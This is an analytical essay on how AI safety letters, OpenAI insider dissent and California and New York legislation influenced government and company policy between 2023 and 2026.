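Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed this letter, which did not oblige them to do anything. Two months earlier, they had refused to sign one that would have stopped their work. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, and Ilya Sutskever, one of the scientists behind GPT. No leader of Meta signed. Hassabis said he would have liked another sentence about AI's benefits, but wanted credible people to contradict the claim that there was no risk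 at all.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers wanted to open up discussion and create "common knowledge", so that experts who worried in private would see how many others did too. They achieved this almost at once. The statement's effect on policy is harder to judge by comparing its demand with the outcome, because nearly any government action on AI could count as making AI risk a priority. The reasons officials gave for acting are better evidence of its influence.

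Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, reposted the statement and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully" at it (STV News, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). In an October 2023 speech, he quoted the statement in full and argued that leaders have a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers "themselves warn of these risks" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*).

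Sunak quoted the statement and gave it as a reason for policy, which few heads of government have ever done with a campaign letter. He was impressed mainly by who had signed it, so it worked largely as insider advocacy, even though a campaign group wrote and published it.

### What governments did, and when

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 March | The pause letter becomes public. The British government publishes a white paper on AI regulation |
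| 17 April | Twelve members of the European Parliament respond to the pause letter |
| 4 May | Vice President Kamala Harris and President Biden meet the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| June | Sunak announces a global summit and a deal on access to the labs' models |
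| 21 July | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House |
| 26 October | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute |
| 30 October | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 1–2 November | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park |

Judging by timing alone, the pause letter could plausibly have caused everything in the table after March. The extinction statement fits the timing less well, since both meetings with the chief executives took place before it came out.

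### Washington

According to the White House (2023), the meeting of 4 May covered openness about AI systems, ways to test them, and protecting them from attack. The July commitments covered much the same subjects. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test models for security before releasing them, share information about risks and invest in cybersecurity, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). Officials had therefore settled much of the agenda before the extinction statement existed. Meta made the same promises although its leaders hadn't signed it.

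The commitments are on the third rung, but they required little of companies that were under no great pressure. OpenAI had already spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, mostly with its own staff. A company's promise to continue an existing practice can be useful because it makes the practice harder to stop, but it is weak evidence of a change in conduct.

Executive Order 14110 was a binding rule. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, reported that it used the 1950 Defense Production Act to make leading developers share safety test results with the government. Biden also told a federal standards agency to write safety standards and the Commerce Department to issue guidance on watermarking. The order also required companies to report very large computing clusters. The pause letter had asked for watermarks, tracking of computing power and oversight of the most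 capable systems, so the order matches several of its requests quite well.

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, explained the order differently. He said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Biden also thought that the government had acted too late on social media. At Camp David he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which Reed said gave the president plenty more to worry about. Boak and O'Brien traced the emphasis on watermarking to the fake images. Without Reed's interview, the watermarking clause would look like a result of the letter.

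Labour and civil rights groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, also pressed the White House to make the order deal with harms AI was already causing. In Biden's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), Harris, who spoke first, said that the administration's work on AI began before the technology captured global attention. The record partly supports her. The White House had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022, and the government's standards agency had released a framework for managing AI risks two months before the pause letter.

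None of these accounts mentions either letter, and a president, unlike a lab facing a blockade, has little reason to hide such an influence. The letters probably helped make AI a subject that a president was expected to deal with, but they are unlikely to have determined what the order contained.

On 25 October the Future of Life Institute joined Encode Justice, a youth group, in a more specific letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, which asked Washington for three policies. The letter had little chance of changing the order, which Biden and his aides finalised the next day without a licensing system.

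### London

The case that the letters changed policy is stronger in Britain. The government's white paper of 29 March 2023 proposed leaving AI to existing regulators and briefly dismissed existential risk as improbable. By October, Sunak was warning that people might lose control of a superintelligence and was funding a public body to test for that risk.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives the most detailed account of the Downing Street meeting. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME that Sunak surprised the chief executives by asking why they had signed a declaration that put AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. He then got each of them to agree to let British officials test their models before release.

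The dates don't quite fit, because the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) is dated 24 May, six days before the statement was published. Sunak may have heard about it in advance, as the organisers must have been collecting signatures by then, or TIME's sources may have merged two conversations. Either way, the labs had agreed to give access before the statement was public, so its publication can't have caused that agreement.

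The taskforce that later became the institute also predated the statement. The government had set it up in April with £100 million, on the model of the Covid vaccine taskforce. The strong emphasis on extreme risks came afterwards. In June the government made Ian Hogarth the taskforce's chair. TIME's *Ian Hogarth* describes him as an investor in more than 50 AI companies who had written a widely read newspaper article in April about the race to "God-like" AI. Like the signatories of the letters, Hogarth had made his argument in public, but he affected policy mainly through the job he then got.

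Sunak announced the summit in early June, days after the extinction statement, when policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). Matt Clifford, whom Sunak had appointed to help prepare it, gave a more measured explanation in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), though he called the moment the calm before the storm. He said ChatGPT had put a powerful system in the hands of the public, and companies were about to spend far more on successors whose abilities neither they nor the government could predict.

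Clifford's account points to ChatGPT as the main cause, which would explain both the letters and the government's response. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, thought much the same in 2023. Think tanks like his had petitioned the government for years, and he thought that circumstances had changed and doubted that the think tanks had become any better at petitioning.

ChatGPT prompted governments to act on AI that year, but Sunak's advisers are a likely reason Britain chose extinction as a theme while Washington mostly talked about fraud, fake images and discrimination. Hassabis was a government adviser and a signatory, according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*, and he spoke alongside Sunak that June. Henry de Zoete, the prime minister's adviser on AI, led work on the summit and the institute, according to the Oxford Martin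 School's *Henry de Zoete*.

Sunak also wanted Britain to be the home of a global AI regulator. The evidence suggests that the statement gave him a respectable reason for a course that his advisers already favoured and that suited his ambitions. The statement may have brought the summit forward, and it probably made extreme risks more prominent there.

Clifford told the committee that the summit had produced four main results:

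- All 28 countries present, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.
- They commissioned a report on the state of the science, with Bengio, who had signed both letters, as its chair.
- Nine companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models for the most extreme risks before releasing them.
- The participants agreed to hold two more summits.

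None of this was law. Sunak had said in October that his answer was "not to rush to regulate".

### What lasted

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden issued it. This ended the duty to share test results. Neither issuing nor revoking an executive order needs a vote in Congress, so both can happen quickly.

The British institute has lasted longer, though it relies on voluntary agreements. Labour kept it after replacing the Conservatives in government in July 2024, and in February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute to stress crime and national security. According to Transformer, it has recruited leading researchers from the labs and inspired similar institutes in other countries.

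The institute has also changed what the labs do, which is the top rung of the ladder. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models that the public couldn't yet use. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had let it examine unreleased models, which none of them had done for a government before.

However, the companies kept control of the terms. The original deal promised only "early or priority access". Officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that would let anyone holding them copy a model. The labs refused, and the government backed down because officials thought good relations with the companies mattered more. Officials did get the labs to promise not to keep logs of the tests. The institute often doesn't publish its results or disclose whether a company acted on them, so outsiders can't tell whether the testing has made a model safer.

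The gains were real and quite durable but narrow, much as the research on insiders predicts.

### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute published its next major letter on 22 October 2025. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The letter gave no fixed end date for the prohibition and didn't specify who would enforce it, or how.

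The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence drew far more varied supporters than the 2023 letters. More than 700 prominent people signed at first, including Prince Harry, Virgin founder Richard Branson and former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also lists Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders. Hinton and Bengio signed again. The total passed 50,000 within weeks and later reached 134,015, more than four times that of the pause letter.

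The signatories may have agreed on the letter's wording but disagreed about its meaning. Russell, who also signed, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but simply a requirement for adequate safety measures. A legislator writing the letter into law would have to decide whether Russell was right.

In a poll the institute released at the same time, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it was safe, and 5% supported the existing, unregulated approach. Tegmark announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure appears to be everyone outside the 5%, which would include people who were undecided and people who wanted fast development with some rules. The 64% is a sounder measure of support for the letter.

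The statement received wide press coverage, from Fox to The Guardian, but has had less effect on policy. No government has prohibited the development of superintelligence, and most of the well-known signatories with experience of government had already left office. In March 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with the institute on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions, neither of which concerns superintelligence. This fits the finding that people are more willing to act on present harms, particularly to children, than on extinction. So far, the evidence shows only that the statement reached the lowest rung, attention.

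The letter with the most signatures therefore has the weakest record, while a single sentence with a few hundred names has the best. One explanation is that Sunak relied on the names of frontier lab heads, and Hardin's list of notable signatories in 2025 includes none. But circumstances had also changed. In 2023 a surprised prime minister was looking for a position on AI, and by late 2025 the American government had already thrown out its predecessor's rules. The demands differed too. Sunak could quote the extinction statement without committing himself to anything, but a leader who endorsed the 2025 statement would have to stop somebody's AI development. None of the three letters made a difficult demand and was also signed by the people who would have to meet it.

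## Insider dissent at OpenAI, 2023 to 2025

People who objected from inside OpenAI often risked their jobs, their seats on the board or shares worth millions of dollars, while the lab leaders who signed the extinction statement gave up nothing. Between 2023 and 2025, the insiders tried almost every method open to them: directors used their votes, researchers resigned, former staff leaked documents and signed public letters, and some went to court or to state officials. Because all this happened at one company within two years, differences between companies can't explain why some attempts worked and others failed.

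### The board removes Sam Altman, November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at most things, benefits everyone. By 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computing, so it set up a for-profit company under the charity's control. Under the terms in OpenAI (2019), investors and staff could earn a limited return, up to 100 times their money for the first investors, and the charity would own everything above the limit. Only a minority of the charity's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The company told investors that it would be wise to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*.

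On paper, a majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors or staff. Four of them dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples.

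The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that by the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 staff had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, unless the three directors still holding out resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever had changed sides. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that investors also wanted Altman back and that Microsoft had signalled it would not object. On Tuesday the board agreed to rehire Altman, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

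The directors legally controlled OpenAI, but its value lay mostly in its staff. Because Microsoft was ready to hire them, the staff could carry out their threat to leave with little risk to themselves, which would have left the directors in control of a company with few employees. Sutskever later testified that he signed the staff letter to keep the company from being destroyed. The directors had also made themselves easy to oppose by warning nobody and publishing no evidence. In Hirschman's terms, the threat of exit gave the staff an almost irresistible voice, which they used against the dissenters.

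The directors' reasons came out in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI reached trial. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Mira Murati, the technology chief whom the board had made interim chief executive, was asked whether she had thought Altman honest at the time and answered "Not always", according to The Standard's *Musk’s failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*. Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late. The jury therefore did not decide whose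 account was right.

OpenAI's own account rests on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers concluded that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct did not require dismissal. They attributed the firing to a loss of trust, not to concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale was working for a committee of the board that had replaced those directors and, according to Tech Brew, never produced a written report. But Toner also testified that the main issue was trust.

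The dismissal was therefore partly an attempt to change AI policy, but mainly a test of whether a board with a safety mission could control its chief executive. Within four days it was clear that the board could not. The crisis did lead to some reforms, which OpenAI announced along with the review: a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, new board committees and an anonymous whistleblower hotline for staff and contractors. These have some value, but nobody had threatened to resign over them, and the new directors chose what they would contain.

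### The safety researchers leave, May 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI had set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike led it, and OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means processing power, which comes from scarce, expensive chips.

Both leaders left in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his long disagreement with OpenAI's leadership over priorities had reached breaking point (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups.

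Days later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to its 20%. Half a dozen people familiar with its work said that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the promised share. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or almost nothing until the fourth year. Most of the sources thought the shortage had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever stopped coming to work and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. One said instead that the team had been short of chips from the start. If that is right, the failed dismissal did the team less harm than most of the sources believed.

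OpenAI did not comment on Kahn's report. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had already replied to Leike, thanking him and promising more safety work. They wanted to focus on rigorously testing models under development and do less theoretical research on future ones. Many safety researchers would side with Altman in this disagreement about method, but it doesn't explain why the company promised the chips and then refused to provide them.

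Leike complained that safety work had too few resources and too little priority, and the immediate result was that OpenAI disbanded his team. At least six other safety researchers had left in the months before, so the company was losing its critics in the way Hirschman described.

The resignations may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to form a Safety and Security Committee at the end of May, with many of its directors as members. VentureBeat described this as OpenAI's attempt to meet its critics on its own terms. The timing fits, but OpenAI said in the same announcement that it had begun training its next frontier model, which would have been a good reason to form the committee anyway. By late 2025 the committee had the power to halt the release of a new model. That is a stronger safeguard than anything Leike's team had, although state officials were by then reviewing OpenAI's structure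 and may deserve more of the credit.

### The exit agreements

The resignations also made journalists wonder why people who left OpenAI said so little about it. On 17 May, the day Leike posted his criticisms, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that she had seen the agreement OpenAI gave to departing staff. Willison (2024) reproduces the main passage. It barred them for life from criticising OpenAI or even admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, meaning the shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, had refused to sign.

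Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his statement, in which he said he was embarrassed by the provision and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

On 22 May Vox published a second report, based on leaked documents. These included incorporation papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that allowed the company to take back equity, Business Insider reported. Other senior executives had signed similar papers, according to Gizmodo, and the company had given some staff only a week to accept the terms. Staff had been raising concerns internally since the first report. Some particularly disliked the link between their shares and their silence, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*OpenAI Releases Former Staffers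 From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024).

OpenAI gave way on 23 May, six days after the first report. In a message to former staff, it promised not to cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. In a statement carried by NBC Los Angeles, it also said it would remove the ban on criticism from its standard paperwork and release former staff from it, unless both sides had promised not to criticise each other. A spokesperson said OpenAI was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only now.

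OpenAI's reversal on its exit terms is the closest match between demand and result in the company's recent history. Critics wanted it to stop threatening former employees' shares and let them speak freely, and it agreed to both within days. At each stage it was responding to a specific report, and Altman's apology directly addressed Vox's story. OpenAI said the terms didn't reflect its values, but that doesn't explain the timing.

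OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February and started to fix it in April. If so, the press only sped up a change that was already coming. Vox, however, had documents dated 29 April that still contained the old terms. OpenAI was also in other trouble that week because the actress Scarlett Johansson had accused it of imitating her voice in ChatGPT. King's research on boycotts suggests that a company in this position is more likely to concede. This may explain why OpenAI gave way so quickly, but not what it conceded, because the dispute over Johansson's voice had nothing to do with exit agreements.

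The change has held up fairly well. In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit (Fortune, 2025). One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the exit practices. Under the old terms, Markov could have lost his shares for saying this. He worked for Anthropic, a competitor, by then, so his judgement of Altman calls for some caution. OpenAI still had some hold over its former staff, because they could usually sell their shares only when the company arranged a sale.

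The agreements may also have affected the board crisis of November 2023. The directors were asking people to trust their account of Altman while former staff who could have supported it had a strong financial reason to stay quiet. Nobody has shown that any of those former staff would have changed the outcome by speaking.

### The right to warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six remained anonymous, according to TIME. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories argued that the labs know far more about the dangers of their systems than governments do, and that ordinary whistleblower laws are of little help because they mostly protect people who report crimes. Building a dangerous AI system may not be illegal. They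 asked the labs to make four promises:

- not to ban criticism of a company over risks, or punish it by withholding earned equity;
- to let current and former staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to allow staff to discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

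OpenAI had already conceded most of the first demand, and its hotline met part of the second, though a company hotline isn't a channel to a regulator. It responded to the letter by saying it was proud of its safety record. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories had revealed very little. Kokotajlo's one specific allegation in the accompanying news coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements may have prevented the signatories from saying more. This is plausible, but outsiders still had to take much of their case on trust.

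The letter's main ideas later reached Congress. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would forbid employers to punish people who report "AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations". A security weakness needn't break any law, so the bill answers the signatories' complaint about existing protections. The bill is narrower than the letter in other ways. His office's announcement, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, described protection for people who take their concerns to the federal government, including Congress, whereas the letter also wanted staff to be able to go to the public.

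Grassley's office cited AI companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements to justify the bill. That is good evidence that those agreements influenced the bill, but weaker evidence that the letter did. Grassley had championed whistleblowers in many other fields for decades, so the subject would have appealed to him anyway. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, also pushed for the bill by writing to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it.

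Congress has not passed Grassley's bill. Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows no progress since the Senate referred it to committee on the day he introduced it. A Steptoe (2026) tracker of selected AI legislation, updated that June, lists only one enacted federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. California included whistleblower protections for lab staff in its 2025 safety law, SB 53. At the federal level, the letter and the exit agreements have so far only put whistleblower protection on the agenda.

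### The fight over the restructuring

In 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to free its business from the charity's control. Altman argued that the company would need hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions, to supply AI to everyone who wanted it. In his view, the limit on investors' returns had made sense when a single AGI project looked likely to dominate, but it didn't suit a market with several strong competitors.

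Former staff objected that investors had accepted the charity's control in writing, and that the charity existed to protect the public. The twelve who filed the brief in Musk's case in April 2025 were part of a wider campaign. That month, a group including former OpenAI staff, Hinton and Russell published *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. In both states the attorney general oversees charities and can go to court if a charity misuses its assets. The campaigners could therefore appeal to two officials with the power to hold up the deal, without having to persuade Altman.

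On 5 May OpenAI abandoned the plan to end the charity's control. Board chair Bret Taylor said in the announcement (OpenAI, 2025) that the directors had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of both attorneys general. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated mission as well as its shareholders. The charity would control it and own a large stake.

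Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) observed that Altman got only part of what he wanted. But he did remove the limit on investors' returns, so the charity no longer has a claim to everything above it. OpenAI argues that the charity gained something more useful in exchange, a stake in the company. In September 2025 OpenAI valued the planned stake at more than $100 billion, which would make the charity one of the richest philanthropic organisations in the world. The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025, and the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

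The evidence of cause is unusually good here because OpenAI explained its decision, but it credited the attorneys general and civic leaders and didn't mention its former staff. Musk's lawsuit also threatened the restructuring, and many California charities and community groups were lobbying against it. Former staff could add inside knowledge of the promises OpenAI had made to the people it hired.

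Critics kept up the pressure after the May decision. In June two non-profit watchdogs published *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of legal documents, press reports and insider accounts that Nolan (2025) described as a challenge to the company's governance and safety culture. The arrangement has lasted for more than a year, during which Musk lost in court. The foundation's control will be harder to defend when OpenAI sells shares to the public, because the foundation will then face a much larger group of investors.

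### Why some of these efforts worked

Insiders got clear results twice, on the exit agreements and, with many allies, on keeping the charity in control of the company. Both times they asked for something specific that OpenAI could grant without slowing its research. OpenAI could easily remove a clause from a contract, and it could keep the charity in charge and still raise money. Leike wanted OpenAI to change its priorities, which would have meant taking chips away from the products that pay for them.

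Documents also helped. Altman's denial might have ended the story of the exit agreements if Vox had not published papers with his signature. The campaigners against the restructuring could quote promises OpenAI made in 2019. In November 2023 Sutskever had a memo, but the directors kept it private and asked 770 people to accept their conclusion without it. A court later heard the evidence, but too late to help the directors.

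Bad press did not get the Superalignment team the chips OpenAI had publicly promised it. Fortune reported that the company had broken its 20% compute pledge, but no regulator, court or contract could make OpenAI keep it, and the team couldn't prove exactly how much it was owed. The exit agreements created a clearer problem for OpenAI. A Californian employment lawyer had called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual", and any engineer considering a job offer could see that the shares might come with a ban on criticizing the company. OpenAI also needed the cooperation of two attorneys general for its restructuring. Press coverage seems to have worked best when it made a legal or recruiting problem harder to ignore.

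Two successes at one company are too few to support a firm generalisation, and the cases that became public are probably the ones in which insiders had the best evidence. The successes fit the prediction that insiders win narrow concessions, but they fit less well with the idea that only large groups can win them. The largest group of insiders, the 747 who signed the November 2023 letter, restored the chief executive whom the safety-minded directors had removed. The exit agreements became public largely because one man turned down his shares and somebody leaked the paperwork, although anger among current staff then gave OpenAI a reason to settle the matter quickly.

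## State laws in California and New York

The whistleblower rules that California adopted in 2025 come from a much larger bill that failed. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have made companies legally responsible for keeping their most powerful models from causing a catastrophe. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls the first frontier AI law. New York passed a strong law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025 and had weakened it by March 2026.

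Bills are useful evidence of influence because the drafts survive. Anyone can compare them, see which duties disappeared, and ask who wanted them gone.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", defined as mass deaths from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage, and comparable harm by a model acting with little human supervision.

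Before training began, a company would have had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down quickly, and write a safety plan explaining how it would test for danger. Before release, it would have had to assess the risk and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, a common standard in American law. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Firms that rent out computing power would have had to identify any customer using enough of it to train such a model.

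The attorney general could sue companies that broke the rules. If a violation hurt people, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For the cheapest model covered, those limits were $10 million and $30 million.

None of this amounted to a pause, but SB 1047 contained some version of most of the longer-term measures in the March 2023 pause letter.

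### Supporters and opponents

Three campaign groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the non-profit behind the extinction statement; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. Hinton and Bengio backed the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Elon Musk also backed it, though his company would have had to comply.

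On 9 September 2024, more than a hundred current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI published a letter urging Newsom to sign the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and that labs could feasibly test for these dangers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, so many of the signatories were contradicting their current or former employers. Later that month, more than a hundred actors and entertainers, including Mark Ruffalo and Jane Fonda, also asked Newsom to sign.

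OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate such risks, and that a state law could drive people and companies out of California. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI, replied in a letter that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but was opposing it now that it was under consideration.

The investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator also fought the bill, arguing that it would hurt start-ups. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, thought it would damage research on open models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers, and might stop publishing models if it could be blamed for what strangers did with them. The final text partly addressed this by limiting the shutdown duty to models that the developer still controlled. Anyone who spent more than $10 million on substantially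 retraining a model took on the duties for the new version.

Eight California Democrats in Congress, including Ro Khanna and Scott Peters, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, called it well-intentioned but ill informed.

A survey in late August for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that 70% of Californian respondents supported the bill, while one for the California Chamber of Commerce found 28% support. This gap mostly reflects how the pollsters described a bill that few people had heard of, so Newsom could find a poll to support either decision.

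### Anthropic's amendments

Anthropic took a position between the two sides, offering in July 2024 to support the bill if Wiener changed it. It wanted the state to punish companies whose carelessness had led to a catastrophe rather than police safety plans before anything had gone wrong. It also opposed the new agency Wiener had proposed, the Frontier Model Division.

The bill had already become milder. The first version required developers to decide before training whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities, with a margin for error. That summer, a California State Assembly analysis proposed putting the Division under a new Board of Frontier Models. In August, Wiener cut the Division from the bill and kept only the board. He also removed criminal penalties for lying to the state about safety and limited the attorney general's power to seek fines before any harm occurred.

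On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. He did not ask Newsom to sign it. Wiener said he had worked "all year with open source advocates, Anthropic, and others" to improve the bill, according to CIO Dive.

The evidence that Anthropic changed the text of SB 1047 is strong, and clearer than for anyone else in the fight over the bill. The amendments closely matched its demands and followed within weeks, and the bill's author acknowledged the company's part. But the amendments did not win over OpenAI, Google or Meta, and the bill did not become law.

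### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill regulated models by size and cost. He thought a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, while a large one would face strict duties even when people used it for basic tasks. He thought this approach could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted regulation to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

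Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as OpenAI wanted, but he rejected the company's main argument, writing that a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing. He also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Newsom's objection to size doesn't explain why he signed SB 53 a year later, since it uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves most of its duties for companies with high revenue. The bills differ much more in what they could cost a company. Near the start of his veto message, Newsom pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and earlier that month he had said publicly that the vetoed bill could have a chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, welcomed the veto for much the same reason, arguing that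 the bill had put California's place as the global hub of innovation at risk. Lobbyists pressed this argument on Newsom, but as governor of a state that depends on the technology industry, he might have reached it without them.

In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the three sponsors called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world and promised to keep working on legislation.

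### How SB 53 became law

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leading experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Li, who had opposed SB 1047, co-led the resulting group with Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency, reporting of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers and assessment by outsiders.

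Wiener had meanwhile introduced a new bill, SB 53, which at first covered only whistleblowers and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. In July, within weeks of the report, he added a requirement that large developers publish their safety plans. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report had perhaps given him the green light. In the findings at the start of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature endorsed the experts' principles and cited the governor's report by name. This is unusually direct evidence that a document changed a law, although nearly everything the experts recommended had already appeared in SB 1047 in a stronger form.

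Companies influenced the last stage of the bill. The July version would have required independent audits from 2030. Wiener dropped that requirement when he amended the bill in early September, and Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August asking California to treat companies as compliant if they met similar federal or European standards. The enacted law includes a narrower version, which lets state officials accept a federal rule on reporting incidents in place of California's. OpenAI later praised the law for moving towards harmony with the federal government.

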